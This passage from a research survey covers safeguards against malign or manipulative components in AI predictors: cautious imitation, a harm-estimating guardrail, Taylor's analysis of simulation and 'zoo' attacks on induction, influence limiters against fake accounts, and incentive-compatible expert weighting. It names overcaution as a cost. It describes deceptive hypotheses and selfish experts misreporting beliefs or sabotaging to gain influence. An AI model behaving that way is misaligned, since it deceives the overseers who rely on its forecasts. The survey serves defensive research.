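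The same caution can be excessive. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict that a harmless action is dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit the resulting overcaution. Finding the most cautious theory in the top set is also a difficult search. If a neural network does it approximately, an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

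*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training could produce a predictor that hides harm on purpose. The proposed predictor approximates the posterior given a fixed dataset. The dataset records most text as claims that someone made, so that the predictor learns to explain what people say without adopting their goals. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, which removes the incentive to cause predictable events.

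A guardrail withholds an answer if a predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log odds of harm too much compared with saying nothing. For example, if the predicted chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.3% with it, the log odds rise by 1.1 nats. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, assuming that dangerous predictors are very rare at the start and that training does not happen to favour them.

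The guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the truth, so if the posterior gave most of its weight to malign hypotheses, an accurate approximation would reproduce their influence. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. So far, the method for separating claims from facts is only a list of requirements.

### One model or a mixture

Setting α to 1 shrinks the top set to the single most probable model, and the system follows that model without ever asking. This removes the influence of every dormant copy that takes more bits to describe than its original, because such a copy can never rank first while the two agree.

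Using one model also prevents minor hypotheses from combining their weight. Suppose an honest hypothesis has 40% of the weight and sixty malign ones, with 1% each, make the same false prediction. The malign group dominates a mixture's forecast but has no influence if the system uses only the leading hypothesis. The opposite case is just as easy to construct. If one malign hypothesis has 5% of the weight and a hundred honest ones share the rest equally, the malign one ranks first and determines the whole forecast. In a mixture, it could shift a probability by at most 0.05.

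The choice therefore depends on whether a malign program could be the most probable explanation of the data, which the debate about the universal prior has not settled. The mixture does learn much faster. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note that when the true hypothesis has prior weight w, total error tends to be of order log(1/w) for a mixture and 1/w for the most probable model. If w is 1/1,000, that is about 7 compared with 1,000, leaving out constant factors.

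### Changing the prior

Caution is practical only if the true hypothesis's weight is not too small. In the earlier camera example, the program with agents led by 350 bits. To keep the true program in the top set, α would have to be below about 2^−350, and the bound on queries, which contains 1/α³, would be too large to be useful. In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor considers ways to prevent such a lead, using the example of a system that predicts what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year.

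Solomonoff's prior leaves out the fact that the data reach a predictor, which gives the agents their advantage. One idea is to build this fact in. But the predictor would then be open to the simulation argument. Agents elsewhere could run so many predictors on the same data that a real one should expect the agents' message to come next. A test for simulations would not be enough, because the agents could use physical copies of Earth, which Taylor calls zoos.

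The predictor could weight each case by how much depends on its decision, as in Matolcsi's reply to the simulators. Taylor is pessimistic about this, because the designers would need to know which parts of the universe matter before they had a working predictor. If the measure gave too much importance to some region, agents could exploit the mistake by giving their zoos control of that region.

A penalty on computation might favour a simple model of the person in the room over one that includes a whole civilisation around them. Taylor doubts that the speed prior, one such penalty, would do this, because a program can reason about the chance of being in a zoo without simulating one, and that reasoning may be short and fast. A neural network in which no two connections share a parameter penalises computation much more harshly, because training has to set the parameters for every step separately.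 Christiano considered such networks probably benign. Most modern networks do share parameters. A transformer, for instance, uses the same ones at every position in a text.

A commenter proposed dividing the problem into two parts. The designers would first give the true hypothesis an initial weight not far below that of the malign ones, for example by letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code without adding much to their length. The system would then act cautiously wherever the remaining hypotheses disagree. The cautious imitator could do the second part, but nobody in the discussion showed how to guarantee the first.

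### Limiting influence to past contributions

Websites that recommend books or films face attackers who create fake accounts to promote a product. Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) describes the influence limiter, an algorithm they introduced in 2007. It records how much each rating of an item changed the prediction for a particular user. When that user later rates the item, the algorithm calculates whether each change improved or worsened the prediction.

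Each account starts with a small allowance of c/n, where n is the number of false accounts the system must withstand and c is the total increase in error it can tolerate. The allowance grows when the account's rating reduces the error and shrinks when it increases the error. Before using a new rating, the algorithm scales it down so that the worst possible increase in error is no larger than the allowance. No account can therefore add more than c/n to the error, net of the reductions it has made, and n accounts can add at most c.

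Suppose c is 1, n is 100 and the algorithm measures squared error. The current prediction that a user will like a film is 0.5, and a new rater wants to raise it to 0.9. That change would increase the error by 0.56 if the user dislikes the film, but the rater's allowance is 0.01, so the prediction rises only to 0.51. If the user likes the film, the allowance roughly doubles. After seven successes like this, the rater can raise a prediction to 0.9. If n were 10,000, it would take 14 successes. A false account that repeats what earlier raters have already contributed does not change the prediction, so it gains no allowance.

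The limiter acts before an item's outcome is known, so it could also help with the $100 bet in the earlier example. If the designer measured damage in dollars and knew the stakes beforehand, a component that had saved the user $10 on small bets could add only about $10 to the loss on the large one.

This protection also discards some of the information that honest newcomers provide. Resnick and Sami prove that the loss is of order log(n/c) for each newcomer, and that every equally robust system must lose about as much in the worst case. The system cannot distinguish an expert from a lucky guesser until the rater has a long record, so no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of false accounts.

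The limiter also counts only the immediate change in a prediction. An attacker could submit a rating that does little damage itself but causes the algorithm to make errors when later ratings arrive. Resnick and Sami leave such attacks to future work. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* has a similar goal for people deciding whether to deal with one another. Its protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once.

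### Making honest reports the best way to gain weight

A component whose only goal is influence may still misreport its beliefs if the weighting rule rewards it for doing so. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives an example in which the loss is the absolute distance between forecast and outcome. An expert who believes an event has a 49% chance expects a loss of 0.49 from reporting 0, which is lower than the 0.4998 expected from reporting 0.49. If another expert is certain that the event will happen, the system receives reports of 0 and 1, which average 50%, although the experts' average belief is about 75%.

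*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* proves that honesty is always an expert's best choice exactly when the factor that multiplies its weight is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is highest for an honest report. Squared error gives such a rule, and the result holds even if experts collude to increase their combined weight. If the designer cares about absolute loss, ensuring honesty weakens the performance guarantee. The best honest rule the paper gives without randomisation can lose up to 2 + √2, or about 3.4, times as much as the best expert in the long run. The standard rule can lose 4 times as much as the best expert when experts are selfish, but at most twice as much when they are honest.

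Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, point out that an expert's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so scoring by squared error is no longer enough to ensure honest reports. Suppose there are ten experts with equal weight, nine report 0, and a loss of 1 halves an expert's weight. The tenth believes the event has a 50% chance but gets the highest expected share by reporting about 0.62. This is because the other nine lose half their weight if the event happens, which makes any weight the tenth keeps a larger share of the total. Exaggerating raises its expected share only from 12.6% to 12.7%, but puts its forecast 0.12 above what it believes.

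Their solution updates the shares directly:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)),

where the average weights each expert's loss by its share. The new shares add up to one without rescaling, so the distortion disappears, and with squared error an honest report gives the highest expected share. The regret is at most 2√(T ln K) for K experts and T rounds. For ten experts and 500 rounds that is 68, compared with 24 for Hedge. On forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest, the rule's regret was almost the same as that of ordinary multiplicative weights.

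Keeping experts honest adds more regret when the system learns only from the expert it chose to consult. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) proves a lower bound on the regret of Freeman and colleagues' rule in this setting. According to *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), the rule's worst-case regret over T rounds grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), however the designer tunes it. Ordinary methods achieve a rate close to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

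The guarantee of honesty covers experts who care about their share in the next round. Freeman and colleagues also give a rule for experts who plan further ahead, but their evidence that its regret per round shrinks comes only from simulations. Neither rule deters a component that wants influence to misuse it, and the update above still rewards a component for causing events that its rivals did not expect.

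In the table below, w is the true hypothesis's prior weight.

| Method | What it assumes | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious imitator | The true model is in the class, α is well below w, and a demonstrator is available | The true model stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w, and queries become rarer | Frequent early queries, and no practical way to compute it for large classes |
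| Highest harm estimate in the top set | The true theory is in the class and α is below δ × w | The true risk never exceeds the estimate, with probability at least 1 − δ | Blocks many harmless actions |
| Disinterested predictor with a guardrail | Training ignores consequences, and dangerous predictors are rare | Training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, judged by the posterior | Withholds some answers, and parts of the design do not exist yet |
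| Most probable model only | The true model is in the class | Total error of order 1/w | Learns slowly and gives the leading model complete control |
| Penalty on computation | Malign hypotheses need much more computation than honest ones | Nothing proved against malign hypotheses | Penalises honest hypotheses that run slowly |
| Influence limiter | At most n false accounts, and feedback on the items they rate | Immediate damage of at most c in total | Ignores information of order log(n/c) from each honest rater |
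| Freeman and colleagues' update | Components want a larger share in the next round | Honest reports are best, and regret is at most 2√(T ln K) | A weaker regret bound than Hedge's, and no deterrent to sabotage |
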